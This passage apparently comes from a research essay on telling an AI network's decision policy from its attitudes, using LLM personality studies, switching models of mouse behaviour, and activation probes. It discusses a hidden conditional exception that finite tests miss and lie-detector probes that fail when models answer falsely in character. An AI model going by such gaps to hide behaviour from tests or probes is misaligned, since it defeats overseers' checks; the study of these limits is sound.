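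The ten-to-one ratio could come from a weak leaning. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of saving N lives from a country with the curve a ln N + b. If a is the same for two countries, the exchange rate between them is e^(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference in b. A ratio of ten needs a difference of only 2.3a, which is small if the model's utility depends little on the number of lives. The extreme ratio may partly reflect this insensitivity to numbers.

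Some evidence suggests that the preferences carry over from forced choices to open questions. When Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This agreement is far from perfect, but it would be hard to explain if the preferences existed only in forced choices. For the payment network, which must either hold or release the money, a forced choice is closer to the task than a scale with a neutral option.

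### Repeatable scores without a trait

Researchers can also vary the context by reordering and rewording a personality questionnaire. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, gave 25 open models two questionnaires with 71 statements in total. They put the statements in 250 different orders and wrote 100 paraphrases of each. They set the temperature to zero in most experiments, so the variation came mainly from the order and wording. Larger models varied less, but even those with more than 400 billion weights had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale.

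Tosato and colleagues regard this as substantial instability and suggest that current models may lack the architecture for consistent behaviour. A standard deviation of 0.3 can look less dramatic, though, because a model that answers only 4 or 5 would produce it by giving the less common answer one time in ten. That would matter if a single answer could release a large payment, but it is compatible with a fairly stable tendency over many questions.

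Models usually gave more variable answers when they reasoned first, yet most of the GPT-OSS and Qwen models also assigned a higher probability to the answer they gave. This suggests that the variation arises during the reasoning rather than when the model selects its final answer. The researchers raised the temperature to 0.6 for these experiments because reasoning models perform poorly at zero.

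A model's answers to a questionnaire can vary little without reflecting a trait. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) compares 56 models with 20,993 people on a questionnaire of 300 statements. Some statements describe a trait and others its opposite, so someone who agrees that they are talkative should normally disagree that they are quiet. People differed mainly in their traits, while models differed mainly in response bias, such as a tendency to agree with any statement. Five models gave the same number for every statement.

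If the order of the questions made no difference to those five models, their scores would be perfectly stable but would not show whether the models are talkative. The models do have a stable policy, "always choose 4", which is simple and predicts new cases as a policy must, but it is a policy for filling in questionnaires. Similarly, a payment network that answered "hold" to everything would look cautious until its owners asked which payments it should refuse to hold and got the same answer.

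### Fresh conversations and long ones

Variation between conversations with the same start, as in Network C, seems to be small in some settings. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), six models played patients and filled in a symptom questionnaire in 50 independent runs. For five of the models, the standard deviation was only 2–4% of the average score. In 30% of the combinations of question and condition, the model gave the same score all 50 times.

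The researchers then held a neutral conversation of nine exchanges with the simulated patients. In four of the five models they tested this way, the reported symptoms became more severe during the conversation, whereas C settles on one way of behaving at the start and keeps to it. A stable rule could also produce a rise that recurs in every conversation, much as the models that counted letters might rely more on recent letters as their games go on.

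Tosato and colleagues found that answering the whole questionnaire in one conversation, with earlier answers visible, made models with fewer than 50 billion weights much less consistent and larger models more consistent. The comparison included only four larger models. Larger models might have firmer tendencies, or they might be better at keeping new answers in line with the earlier ones they can see.

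To find out whether the payment network is cautious because of its weights or because it follows precedent, researchers could start new conversations with a false record of its earlier answers, in which it released payments hastily. If the caution comes from its weights, the record should have little effect. If the network mainly follows precedent, as C might, it should start releasing payments hastily too. A network could do some of both, and the size of the change would show how much it depends on precedent.

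Other changes of context produce variation more like B's. In *PTCBENCH* (2026), models' personality scores were nearly the same across five trials under neutral conditions but shifted when the researchers described a location or an event. The shifts were limited for models on their own and much larger for some agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks. Agents built with the AutoGen framework scored almost 20 points lower on conscientiousness in several locations. Users who had tested these agents only in five neutral trials would have been too confident that the scores were stable.

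### Self-descriptions and conduct

All of these questionnaires ask a model about itself. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models' answers to personality questionnaires with their behaviour in five tasks. In one task, a model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, having been told that most would earn points and some would lose them. In another, it answered a moral dilemma and was then given the same dilemma again with a user's contrary opinion.

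In people, some personality traits predict behaviour in tasks like these. For the models, only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction human studies would suggest, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

This isn't strong evidence that the models' conduct was unstable. When the researchers analysed a single model, they looked for links between its self-descriptions and its behaviour across runs that differed in prompt, temperature and random draw. If a model always described itself as cautious and always turned over three cards, the analysis would miss this perfect match because there would be no variation to link. Latent state-trait theory gives zero consistency to 100 identical people for the same reason.

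A further experiment by Han and colleagues avoids this problem. They told models to be agreeable, which greatly changed the models' self-descriptions but barely changed their behaviour. Someone could easily tell from a model's questionnaire answers whether it had received the instruction, but could hardly tell from how often it gave in to the user. On the researchers' common scale, the coefficient was 3.95 for self-described agreeableness and 0.03 for giving in.

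Latent state-trait theory treats the difference between questionnaires and tasks as a method effect. This difference can exist even when self-descriptions and conduct are both stable, as in the case of Juliet, whose sincere declarations and biased reactions both lasted for years. The models in this experiment did not reason before answering, so the gap may be different in newer models.

A model's self-ratings and observers' ratings of it can also diverge during a conversation. *Stable Personas* (2026) followed models playing characters with a strongly marked trait. Between the 6th and the 18th turn, the models' self-ratings rose by only 0.2 points on average, while observers' ratings fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on the prompt format. A researcher who relied on self-ratings would have concluded that the characters were stable.

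The payment network's owners should therefore give little weight to output describing it as careful with money, even if that description appears in every run. Its behaviour across a thousand simulated payments would be better evidence. The simulations should resemble real payments, because a model that behaves consistently in a card game may take different risks with invoices.

### Caution or suspicion

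Dividing up the variance in a network's behaviour shows where that behaviour changes and where it stays the same, but it is less clear whether this can separate a policy from an attitude. The most promising approach is to vary the content of the decisions. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, did this with models' ratings of words. They separated what all the models agreed on from each model's tendency to rate everything higher or lower, and from its unusual ratings of particular words. These unusual ratings accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, more than chance would explain.

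A tendency to rate everything higher resembles a policy, while an unusual rating of one word resembles an attitude. The payment network's owners could make the same comparison with several other networks. If their network holds more payments of every kind than the others do, it may have a cautious policy. If it holds more only among payments to restaurants, it may have an attitude like the bank manager's distrust of restaurants.

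But a network could also hold more payments of every kind because it overestimates how common fraud is. Suppose it holds a payment whenever its estimate of the fraud risk is above a threshold. One network adds two percentage points to every realistic estimate and has a threshold of 3%. Another estimates the risk correctly and has a threshold of 1%. They will make the same decision about every payment, so repeated tests can't distinguish them, although only the second has the stricter policy.

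The owners could tell the two networks apart by supplying the risk themselves. If a trusted report puts the risk for a payment at 2%, and both networks use that figure, the first will release the money and the second will hold it. But a network that assigns a high risk of fraud to everything may also discount the report, and it would then hold the payment just as the stricter one does.

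## One noisy policy or several alternating ones

Networks A, B and C differed in how often they held payments in each setting, but the comparison ignored the order of their decisions. The order can help show whether an agent has a single policy with random slips or alternates between several policies. Neuroscientists have studied this question through lapses, the errors that animals make even when the evidence is clear. In the basic drift-diffusion model, errors almost vanish as the evidence gets stronger, but rodents can lapse on 10–20% of trials.

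### Slips or spells

The classic lapse model assumes one strategy plus random slips. On most trials the animal weighs the evidence, and on the rest it ignores the evidence and guesses. If x is the strength of the stimulus, positive when it is on the right, then

P(right) = g + (1 − g − h) / (1 + exp(−(b + wx)))

Here w is the weight the animal gives to the stimulus, b is its bias towards one side, and g and h are the chances of a rightward and a leftward guess. If g and h are both 0.1, the animal will be correct at most 90% of the time, however strong the evidence. Guesses occur independently across trials, so the animal is as likely to guess after another guess as after ten careful choices.

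A mouse could also produce the same averages by switching between strategies. Suppose the evidence is always clear and half the stimuli are on each side. If the mouse answers perfectly for 80 trials, then goes left on the next ten and right on the ten after that, whatever it sees, it will also be correct 90% of the time. To distinguish this from a single noisy policy, Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, used a model that takes the order of trials into account.

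In the hidden Markov model, the animal is in one of several states on each trial. Each state has its own weights for the stimulus, the bias, the previous choice and the side of the previous stimulus. After each trial the animal stays in its state or moves to another, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Researchers see the choices but not the states, which is why the states are "hidden".

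If the chance of staying in a state from one trial to the next is p, a run in that state lasts 1/(1 − p) trials on average, so a chance of 0.98 gives an average of 50 trials. The classic lapse model is a special case with two states, in which the chance of a lapse is the same whether or not the previous trial was a lapse. With a lapse rate of 20%, a run of lapses lasts 1.25 trials on average.

### Inferring hidden states from choices

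To fit the model, Ashwood and colleagues began with a rough guess. They estimated one set of weights from all the mice together, gave every state a slightly different copy, and set a high chance of staying in each state. The procedure then alternates between two steps:

1. Using the current guess, calculate how likely the mouse was to be in each state on each trial.
2. Using these probabilities, re-estimate the weights and the chances of switching. A trial that was 70% likely to belong to a state counts as 0.7 of a trial for that state.

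Each round improves the fit, and the procedure stops when the improvement becomes negligible.

An invented example shows how the first step works. Suppose a mouse has an engaged state and a left-biased state, and a 98% chance of staying in its current state from one trial to the next. When the stimulus is plainly on the right, the mouse wrongly goes left 5% of the time when engaged and 60% of the time when biased. It was certainly engaged on the last trial, and it now makes this error. The chance that it had just switched was 2% before the error and rises to 20% after it, because the error is 12 times as likely in the biased state. A second such error in a row makes it 76% likely that the mouse is biased, and a third makes it 97%.

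The same calculation can use later errors to estimate the mouse's earlier state. Given all three errors, there is an 89% chance that the mouse was already biased when it made the first one. Three errors in a row probably mean a change of state, though an isolated error is probably a slip.

The fitting procedure can get stuck on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so Ashwood and colleagues ran it from 20 starting points. They chose the number of states by fitting the model to 80% of the sessions and testing its predictions on the rest. Extra states can fit noise in the sessions used for fitting, but this doesn't improve predictions for the other sessions.

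### Engaged and biased mice

The main data came from 37 mice trained by the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration between research groups. Each mouse turned a wheel to report whether a striped pattern was on the left or right of a screen. The researchers used at least 3,000 trials per mouse, taken from the first 90 trials of each session, when the pattern was equally likely to appear on either side.

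A three-state model predicted new choices better than the classic lapse model for all 37 mice. It was only 2.8% more accurate on average, but for one mouse, a gain of 0.09 bits per trial over 900 test trials made the observed choices about 10²⁴ times as probable under the three-state model as under the lapse model.

Most mice had one engaged state, in which the stimulus largely determined their choices, and two biased states, one for each side. The same example mouse was correct on 80% of trials overall, 90% when engaged and about 60% when biased. The median mouse was engaged 69% of the time. For the median mouse, runs averaged 24 trials in the engaged state and 12 or 13 in the biased ones. These lengths are at the low end of the "tens to hundreds" of trials given in the researchers' abstract. Mice changed state within 83% of the 2,017 sessions, so the states can't simply be good days and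 bad days.

*Standardized and reproducible measurement of decision-making in mice*, by the International Brain Laboratory, used a model that did not include switching between states and found a common strategy across mice and laboratories. This finding is compatible with switching, because averages may look alike if most mice alternate between the same few states.

Ashwood and colleagues found similar switching in two other experiments. Fifteen mice that judged the rate of a flashing light had four states, and typically began a session in a biased one. In the other experiment, 27 people compared patches of moving dots, and a model with two or three states fitted 24 of them better than the lapse model did. The people's states differed less from each other than the mice's did, since most people seemed to alternate between two fairly engaged strategies with opposite biases. They switched a median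 of six times in a session of about 500 trials.

A model with separate states might just cut a gradual change into pieces. To check this, the researchers compared the three-state model with one whose weights drift a little on each trial. The three-state model did better for all 37 mice. When they simulated mice whose weights did drift, the two models did about equally well, so gradual drift would probably not have produced such a clear difference.

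Other measurements support the states. The model had not used response times, but these also differed between engaged and biased states, and the slowest responses came from the biased states. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* reports a separate experiment in which mice also switched between performance states in tasks with sounds and images.

We would expect slower responses if the evidence stopped influencing the decision variable. *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (2025) combines the drift-diffusion model with switching between an engaged and a lapsed strategy. In the lapsed strategy the drift is zero, so only noise moves the decision variable to a bound. With a bound of 1 and noise of 1, this takes one second on average, compared with 0.76 seconds when the drift is 1. The decision policy changes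 between the two strategies even if the bound stays the same, because the policy includes the weight the animal gives to evidence.

### Lapses as exploration

Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021), in *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, propose that an animal can lapse while paying attention and following a single policy. An animal that isn't sure what each action is worth has a reason to occasionally try the one that seems worse, because it may learn something.

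The rats judged whether a series of clicks, flashes or both was faster or slower than 12.5 events per second, going right for fast and left for slow. Across 17 rats and 347,537 trials, the average lapse rate was 21% with clicks alone, 17% with flashes alone and 6% with both. Clumsy movements at a constant rate would have produced the same lapse rate in all three conditions.

To test whether having both clicks and flashes simply holds a rat's attention better, the researchers combined informative clicks with flashes at a rate so close to the boundary that they gave almost no help. The rats lapsed more often on these trials than on those in which both were informative, even though both kinds of trial should have held their attention equally well.

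In the exploration model, the chance of going right is

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q_right − Q_left)))

where Q is the expected reward of each action and β falls as the animal becomes less certain of those rewards. Suppose a series is plainly fast, so that going right is worth 1 and going left is worth 0. With β = 2, the rat will still go left 12% of the time. If the reward on the right becomes 1.5 times larger, lapses on fast series should fall to 5%, and if it becomes 1.5 times smaller, they should rise to 21%. Lapses on slow series should stay at 12%, because the reward for going left hasn't changed.

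Pisupati and colleagues found that a larger reward on the right reduced lapses on fast series (three rats, 6,976 trials) and a smaller one increased them (three rats, 11,164 trials). Lapses on slow series did not change in either case. If the lapses came from inattentive guessing, they should have changed on both kinds of series, and if they came from clumsy movements, they should not have changed on either. In five other rats, rewarding half of the wrong answers on fast series increased lapses on those series only.

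Some trials required no judgement, because a light showed the rat where the water was. The rats were about 99% correct on these, whatever the size of the rewards, so a general preference for the side with the larger reward doesn't explain the results.

Despite the small number of rats, these experiments are good evidence against simple inattention, but they don't rule out alternating states. Suppose a rat is in a left-biased state on 10% of trials, and a smaller reward on the right raises this to 20%. The rat will lapse more often on fast series but hardly any more on slow ones, where left is correct. We could not tell from average lapse rates whether the rat was switching between states or exploring independently on each trial. The rats' success with the light is some evidence against alternating states, though a biased rat might still follow an obvious light.

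The two groups may be describing the same lapses. Ashwood and colleagues suggest that their biased states could reflect exploration, and Pisupati and colleagues mention that animals might explore in bouts. Fitting a switching model before and after a change in reward would help settle this by showing whether the lapses come in clusters and whether the reward changes how long the clusters last.

### Rules for switching

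An animal that alternates between states may still have a single conditional policy. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* (Mohammadi, Ashwood and Pillow, 2025) lets the chance of switching depend on recent events instead of keeping it fixed. It also analyses 37 mice from the International Brain Laboratory, but includes stretches of trials in which the pattern appeared on one side 80% of the time before the other side became more likely.

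The mice tended to use strategies biased towards the side where the pattern was more likely to appear. Past choices and stimuli predicted switches between the left-biased and right-biased strategies. This looks like a stable rule of leaning towards the side where the pattern has been appearing, even though the bias kept changing.

Mice were more likely to switch from an engaged to a disengaged state after they had earned a lot of water, perhaps because they were no longer thirsty. It isn't obvious whether this switching is a policy. Making less effort for water when it is worth less would serve the mice's goals, as a policy should. If they were just getting drowsy, their policy might have been unchanged but harder to carry out.

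### Different mechanisms, similar behaviour

Even excellent behavioural data can leave the mechanism uncertain, because models with different mechanisms sometimes predict nearly the same choices and response times. O'Connell, Shadlen and colleagues (2018), in *Bridging Neural and Computational Viewpoints on Perceptual Decision-Making*, give the example of slow decisions that are less accurate than fast ones. This pattern could arise because the bound falls during each decision, or because the quality of the evidence varies between trials while the bound stays constant.

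To illustrate the second explanation, suppose the bound is always 1 and the noise is 1. On half the trials the drift is 1.5, and the observer takes 0.60 seconds on average and is correct 95% of the time. On the other half the drift is 0.5, and the observer takes 0.92 seconds on average and is correct 73% of the time. The slower decisions are less accurate even though the bound never falls. A falling bound would be part of the policy, whereas the varying drift might come from wandering attention.

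Researchers can write the same idea as a simpler or a more complicated model, which limits simplicity as a reason for choosing between ideas. O'Connell and colleagues describe a comparison by Hawkins and colleagues in which constant bounds explained most data sets better than falling bounds. That comparison penalised models for extra parameters, and the models with falling bounds had several. In a later comparison, including a bound that fell in a straight line, which needs fewer parameters, improved the model.

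Better-designed experiments can eliminate some candidate models. Zhou, Wong-Lin and Holmes (2009), in *Time-varying perturbations can distinguish among integrate-to-threshold models for perceptual decision-making*, studied how disturbing the evidence at chosen moments changes decision times. When the evidence is strong relative to the noise, these changes can distinguish drift-diffusion models from models in which the running total of evidence leaks away or amplifies itself. They can't always distinguish a drift-diffusion model with constant drift from one whose drift changes over time.

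O'Connell and colleagues recommend using brain recordings to choose between explanations that fit behaviour equally well, as Hanks and colleagues did when they measured urgency signals directly. *Identifying changes in behavioral strategy from neural responses during evidence accumulation* (DePasquale, 2022) describes a method for inferring rats' changes of strategy from both neural responses and behaviour. This may well work, but the need for neural data implies that behaviour alone was not enough.

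Researchers create a more avoidable problem when they record only accuracy and mean response time. Lerche and Voss (2020), in *When accuracy rates and mean response times lead to false conclusions*, simulated a million combinations of bound, drift and non-decision time, which is the time for seeing the stimulus and moving. Of these, 670 gave an accuracy of 94% and a mean response time of 550 milliseconds. Two of them were:

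| | Observer 1 | Observer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the bounds | 0.965 | 1.670 |
| Drift | 2.84 | 1.60 |
| Non-decision time | 400 ms | 100 ms |

Observer 2 requires 73% more evidence, but comparing only the averages would show no difference in caution. Accuracy and mean decision time determine the bound and drift, but the averages don't show how much of the response time the decision took. The full distribution of response times contains more information. For example, Observer 1 can never respond in under 400 milliseconds, but Observer 2 sometimes can.

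### Goals and planning errors

An agent's choices depend on its goals and how well it pursues them, and an observer can't see either directly. Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that the same behavior therefore fits many combinations of goals and planning errors. They don't think preferring simpler explanations solves the problem.

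As an extreme example, suppose the payment network holds every payment that is probably fraudulent. We could describe it as having the goal of preventing fraud and choosing the best way to achieve it, or as having the goal of letting fraud succeed and always choosing the worst way to achieve it. Both descriptions predict the same decision in every possible case, so neither more data nor a change of incentives could distinguish them. The second description is barely longer than the first, since it only reverses the goal and replaces "best" with "worst".

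The most convincing reply adds an assumption about planning that doesn't come from the choices themselves. For example, we can reasonably assume that agents usually get easy and familiar decisions right by their own standards. Knowing how an agent came about can support this assumption. If developers rewarded a network for preventing fraud, it is hard to see why training would make it want to commit fraud but always fail to pursue it.

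Less perverse pairings matter more in practice. Researchers can use interventions to separate these if they can create a case where the rival explanations make different predictions. For example, a trusted risk report could separate the network that overestimates fraud from the one with a stricter threshold.

The argument is also a bigger problem for claims about attitudes than for claims about decision policies. An owner who only wants to predict which payments the network will hold can use either the ordinary description or the perverse one, but someone who wants to know what the network values has to choose between them.

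### Conditions that never arise

Tests can also miss a conditional policy. Suppose the payment network releases money at once when a payment is in a currency it has never handled, but is otherwise cautious. If no test includes a new currency, its test results will match those of a network that is always cautious. Any finite set of tests leaves out some conditions, so it cannot rule out every policy of this kind.

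The mice provide a milder example. Ashwood and colleagues analysed 90-trial stretches in which both sides were equally likely, so those trials alone could not show how a mouse adapts its bias when one side becomes more likely. Mohammadi and colleagues could study this because their data included trials in which one side was more likely.

One reply is that an untested exception makes a rule longer without improving its predictions, so there is no reason to believe the exception exists. That is sensible when nothing else suggests an exception, as with the complicated rules that could be invented to fit any behaviour. But it is a poor reason for confidence in the simple rule if the training data contained no new currencies, or if someone had a motive to insert the exception. The simple rule is then a guess about cases unlike any the owners have seen.

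Random testing gives a more definite answer. If the owners test 3,000 randomly chosen payments and find no exceptions, they can be 95% confident that fewer than one payment in 1,000 triggers one. This applies only to the population they sampled, so it gives no assurance about a currency introduced next year. Even a very rare exception could be expensive.

### Switching models for artificial networks

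As of October 2026, no published study appears to have fitted a switching model to a language model's choices over a long series of decisions. There is some reason to think networks could alternate between policies. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) explains how recurrent networks can produce random transitions between discrete states, even though their activity changes continuously. *Implications of hierarchical Markov models of behavior* (2026) proposes studying trained agents with Markov models originally applied to animals.

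The closest work on language models concerns their activations. In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) fitted a switching model to activations recorded at the end of each sentence of a language model's reasoning. They compared ordinary models with versions trained for reasoning. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) uses a similar method.

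Harrasse and colleagues found that a few states predicted the next activations better than a single state did. This advantage disappeared when they shuffled the sentences, so the states depended on the order of the reasoning. In the reasoning models, the chance of staying in the same state from one sentence to the next averaged between 0.77 and 0.82, which implies runs of about four to six sentences. This persistence rose from 0.70 to 0.82 in one model but fell slightly, from 0.78 to 0.77, in another, although the paper's title suggests a general increase.

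These "latent policy states" correspond to stages of reasoning. A model could go through the same stages on every problem while requiring the same amount of evidence throughout, and it could also become less cautious without changing the order of the stages. To show that the states are decision policies, researchers would need to find that the model weighs evidence differently in each.

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained recurrent networks to find food and water and avoid predators in a simulated world. With their weights frozen, the agents first explored each new arena widely and then returned by direct routes to places they had already found. "Explore until you know the arena, then go back to the food" is one conditional policy, though a switching model might identify two states in the behavior.

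Some of the states found by fitting a hidden Markov model may have little to do with the task. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) fitted these models to the internal activity of agents trained on simulated control tasks. In one type of network, the activity repeated about every four steps in episodes of roughly 500 steps, and the fitted states followed this cycle instead of any recognisable phase of the task. A model with several states will always assign the data to states, so researchers need separate evidence that the states matter.

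### How to test a language model for switching

A suitable study would need long, ordered series of decisions within the same conversation. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) measures consistency across independent runs with identical context, so it can't reveal a state that lasts from one decision to the next. The payment network might instead judge several hundred payments in each conversation. The strength of the evidence should vary at random, and many of the cases should be clear-cut, because lapses are easiest to identify in those.

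The researchers could then fit a single policy, the classic lapse model, a model with gradually drifting weights and a switching model, and compare how well each predicts entire held-out conversations. They would also need to simulate networks with known states and check that the method could recover those states. Ashwood and colleagues ran this check for their mice and found that 3,000 trials per animal were enough when the states were distinct, but they used at least 12,000 in the flashing-light experiment, where the states were harder to separate.

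The network may just be following its earlier choices, so the fitted model should include the previous choice, as it did for the mice. The researchers could also present each of the same payments in a fresh conversation. Long runs should then disappear, because nothing carries over from one conversation to the next. If they remained, either the analysis would be flawed or the order of the payments would be causing them.

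Researchers can also copy a network's state, which they can't do with a mouse. Suppose the fitted model indicates that the network entered a careless state at the 100th payment. Only the text of the conversation carries over from one payment to the next, so researchers could make 50 copies of it at that point and continue each separately with the same new payments. If the network is careless in nearly all the copies, something in the text is sustaining the state. If it is careless no more often than usual, the apparent state was probably a run of chance errors.

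This test requires some randomness in the outputs. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) used a temperature of 0.5 because repeated runs of an agent were identical at zero and much noisier at 1. The best temperature for the payment network might be different, and the choice could affect how often the network switches.

Finally, the researchers could change the incentives, as Pisupati and colleagues did. They might tell the network that the penalty for holding a genuine payment has doubled, while the penalty for releasing a fraudulent one is unchanged. If the network's errors had been independent slips, it should hold fewer plainly genuine payments, with the remaining errors scattered at random. If the errors had come from overcautious spells, they could become just as rare but would still occur in clusters.

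## What a probe of activations can show

Two neural networks that screen payments can make identical decisions even though one overestimates the risk of fraud and the other has a stricter threshold. The calculations behind those decisions presumably differ, so probing the networks' activations might show which network is which.

Suppose researchers train a probe to tell fraudulent payments from genuine ones, using only the activations of one network, and it is right about 95% of new payments. They might then argue as follows:

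1. The probe reads a content from the activations, namely "this payment is fraudulent".
2. The network therefore represents that content.
3. It therefore uses the representation when it decides.
4. It therefore has an attitude at that moment, such as the belief that the payment is fraudulent.
5. It therefore has a standing attitude, such as distrust of this kind of payment, or a cautious policy.

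Each step claims more than the one before it, and the probe could be just as accurate even if a step after the first were wrong.

### How a linear probe works

A linear probe turns a list of activations into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations at a chosen layer and token, w is an equally long list of numbers in the probe, and b is a constant. w·h is the sum of each activation multiplied by the matching number in w. Researchers often call w a direction because the output depends only on how far the activations lie along it.

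For example, if a probe reads two activations, h = (1.2, 0.4), with w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, then w·h is 2.0, and the probe gives a probability of 0.82 that the payment is fraudulent.

To train the probe, researchers run the network on payments they already know to be fraudulent or genuine. The loss for each answer is −log₂ of the probability the probe gave to the correct label. In the example, the loss is 0.29 bits if the payment is fraudulent and 2.45 bits if it is genuine. A program adjusts w and b to minimize the average loss, without changing the network's weights.

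In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding calls a probe successful if its average loss is below some threshold on examples it wasn't trained on. New examples are essential because a probe has so many parameters. A linear probe on the 768 activations of the smallest GPT-2 can normally fit any labelling of 769 payments, even one decided by coin flips.

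The probe's average loss on new examples also shows how much information, at least, the activations carry about the label. If half of the payments are fraudulent, the label has one bit of uncertainty, so an average loss of 0.3 bits means that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits of information about it. A better probe might extract more, so poor performance by one probe doesn't prove that the information is missing.

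### From information to representation

A probe may succeed by memorising, even on new examples. *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, describes a check by Hewitt and Liang called a control task, which replaces the real labels with random ones. For the payment network, researchers could give every customer a random label and use it for all of that customer's payments. Because these labels are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising customers. If the probe scores 95% on fraud and 90% on the random labels, memorising could explain most of its success. If it scores 95% on fraud but only 55% on the random labels, it is probably picking up something about fraud.

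Passing this test still doesn't establish representation. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects probing to the old philosophical idea that a system can represent the world only if it carries information about it, as smoke does about fire. But this condition is easy to meet. The payment network's activations probably also carry information about the length of the customer's name, and we wouldn't use that to explain why the network held a payment.

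Harding proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. Because representations can be wrong, they can explain a system's mistakes. In one of Harding's examples, a language model wrongly judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, possibly because it represents "waltzes" as a verb.

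A good enough probe for risk could help tell the two payment networks apart, because only one of them represents the risk as higher than it is. But when a probe's reading is too high, the error may be in the probe rather than the network. Researchers could check whether the network is also more likely to hold the payments for which the probe's reading is too high.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's criteria make representation relative to a task. The same activations might count as representing fraud when the network screens payments but not when it summarises them. Such criteria may suit an engineer with one application in mind, but a standing attitude should be recognisable in more than one task. The paper also rejects the misrepresentation criterion, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still lead to success in a narrow domain.

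### Truth probes and the word "not"

Researchers have tested probes for truth especially thoroughly. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones on subjects such as animals, cities and companies, and the probes also worked on subjects outside their training data. This looked like evidence that language models represent truth in general.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes for Meta's LLaMA 30b and tested them on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these sentences were true, so guessing would score about 50%.

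| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

For the last column, the probes were trained on the original facts and 550 negated sentences about companies. They still did little better than chance, even though the training data included the positive version of every test sentence and many uses of "not".

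A probe that ignored the word "not" would be wrong about a negated sentence whenever it was right about the original, so it would score 17–19%. The scores in the middle column are higher, but still below chance. The probes had apparently learned some property that goes with truth in positive sentences but often with falsehood in negated ones.

Later probes have largely overcome this problem. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) reports 94% accuracy at telling simple true statements from false ones. But other properties can coincide with truth in the same way. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the examples "true and easily verifiable online" and "true and believed by most Westerners". Researchers can only train probes on claims whose truth they know, and many such claims have all of these properties.

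### Falsehoods told in character

Role-play separates truth from some of the properties that usually accompany it. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer factual questions, first as ordinary assistants and then as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They collected 8,916 answers and asked whether probes could still detect those that contradicted a model's default belief, which they defined as what it consistently says as an assistant when it has no incentive to lie.

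Most of the earlier probes did well at first. But every true answer came with the assistant's instructions and every false one with a character's, so a probe could succeed by detecting which instructions were present. The researchers therefore put both answers after the same character's instructions.

They also created a test in which the correct answer breaks a formatting rule. For example, the model has to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)" and "[11]". The scores below, for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, are the probability that a probe ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing, and 0 means that the probe always ranks the incorrect answer higher.

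| What the probe learned from | Different instructions | Same character's instructions | Correct answer breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| True and false statements, some negated | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same kinds of statement, plus cases where the model must answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

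Near-zero scores in the last column suggest that the first three probes were partly detecting obedience. Models usually tell the truth and follow instructions at the same time, so the training data did little to separate the two for these probes. The researchers trained their own probe, in the bottom row, on cases where telling the truth meant disobeying, so its perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 on the characters is more impressive because its training data included no characters.

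There are probably other misleading properties that nobody has tested for. With Google's Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on the formatting test and two similar ones, but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed a character's instructions.

The same problem would affect a probe for caution. Suppose researchers tell the payment network to be careful in half of its runs and quick in the other half, then train a probe to distinguish them. The probe may only detect which instruction the network received. To find out, they would need runs in which the network requires a lot of evidence despite being told to be quick, or very little despite being told to be careful.

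### Silencing a readable signal

A network might represent information without using it in its decisions. LIP, an area of the monkey brain whose activity tracks accumulating evidence, seemed to be an example. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) recorded from LIP and MT while monkeys judged the direction of motion, then temporarily silenced each area. LIP activity was strongly correlated with the monkeys' choices, but silencing LIP had no measurable effect on them. Silencing MT badly impaired performance, even though its activity was only weakly correlated with the choices. Judging each area's importance by how well its activity predicted choices would have wrongly ranked LIP above MT.

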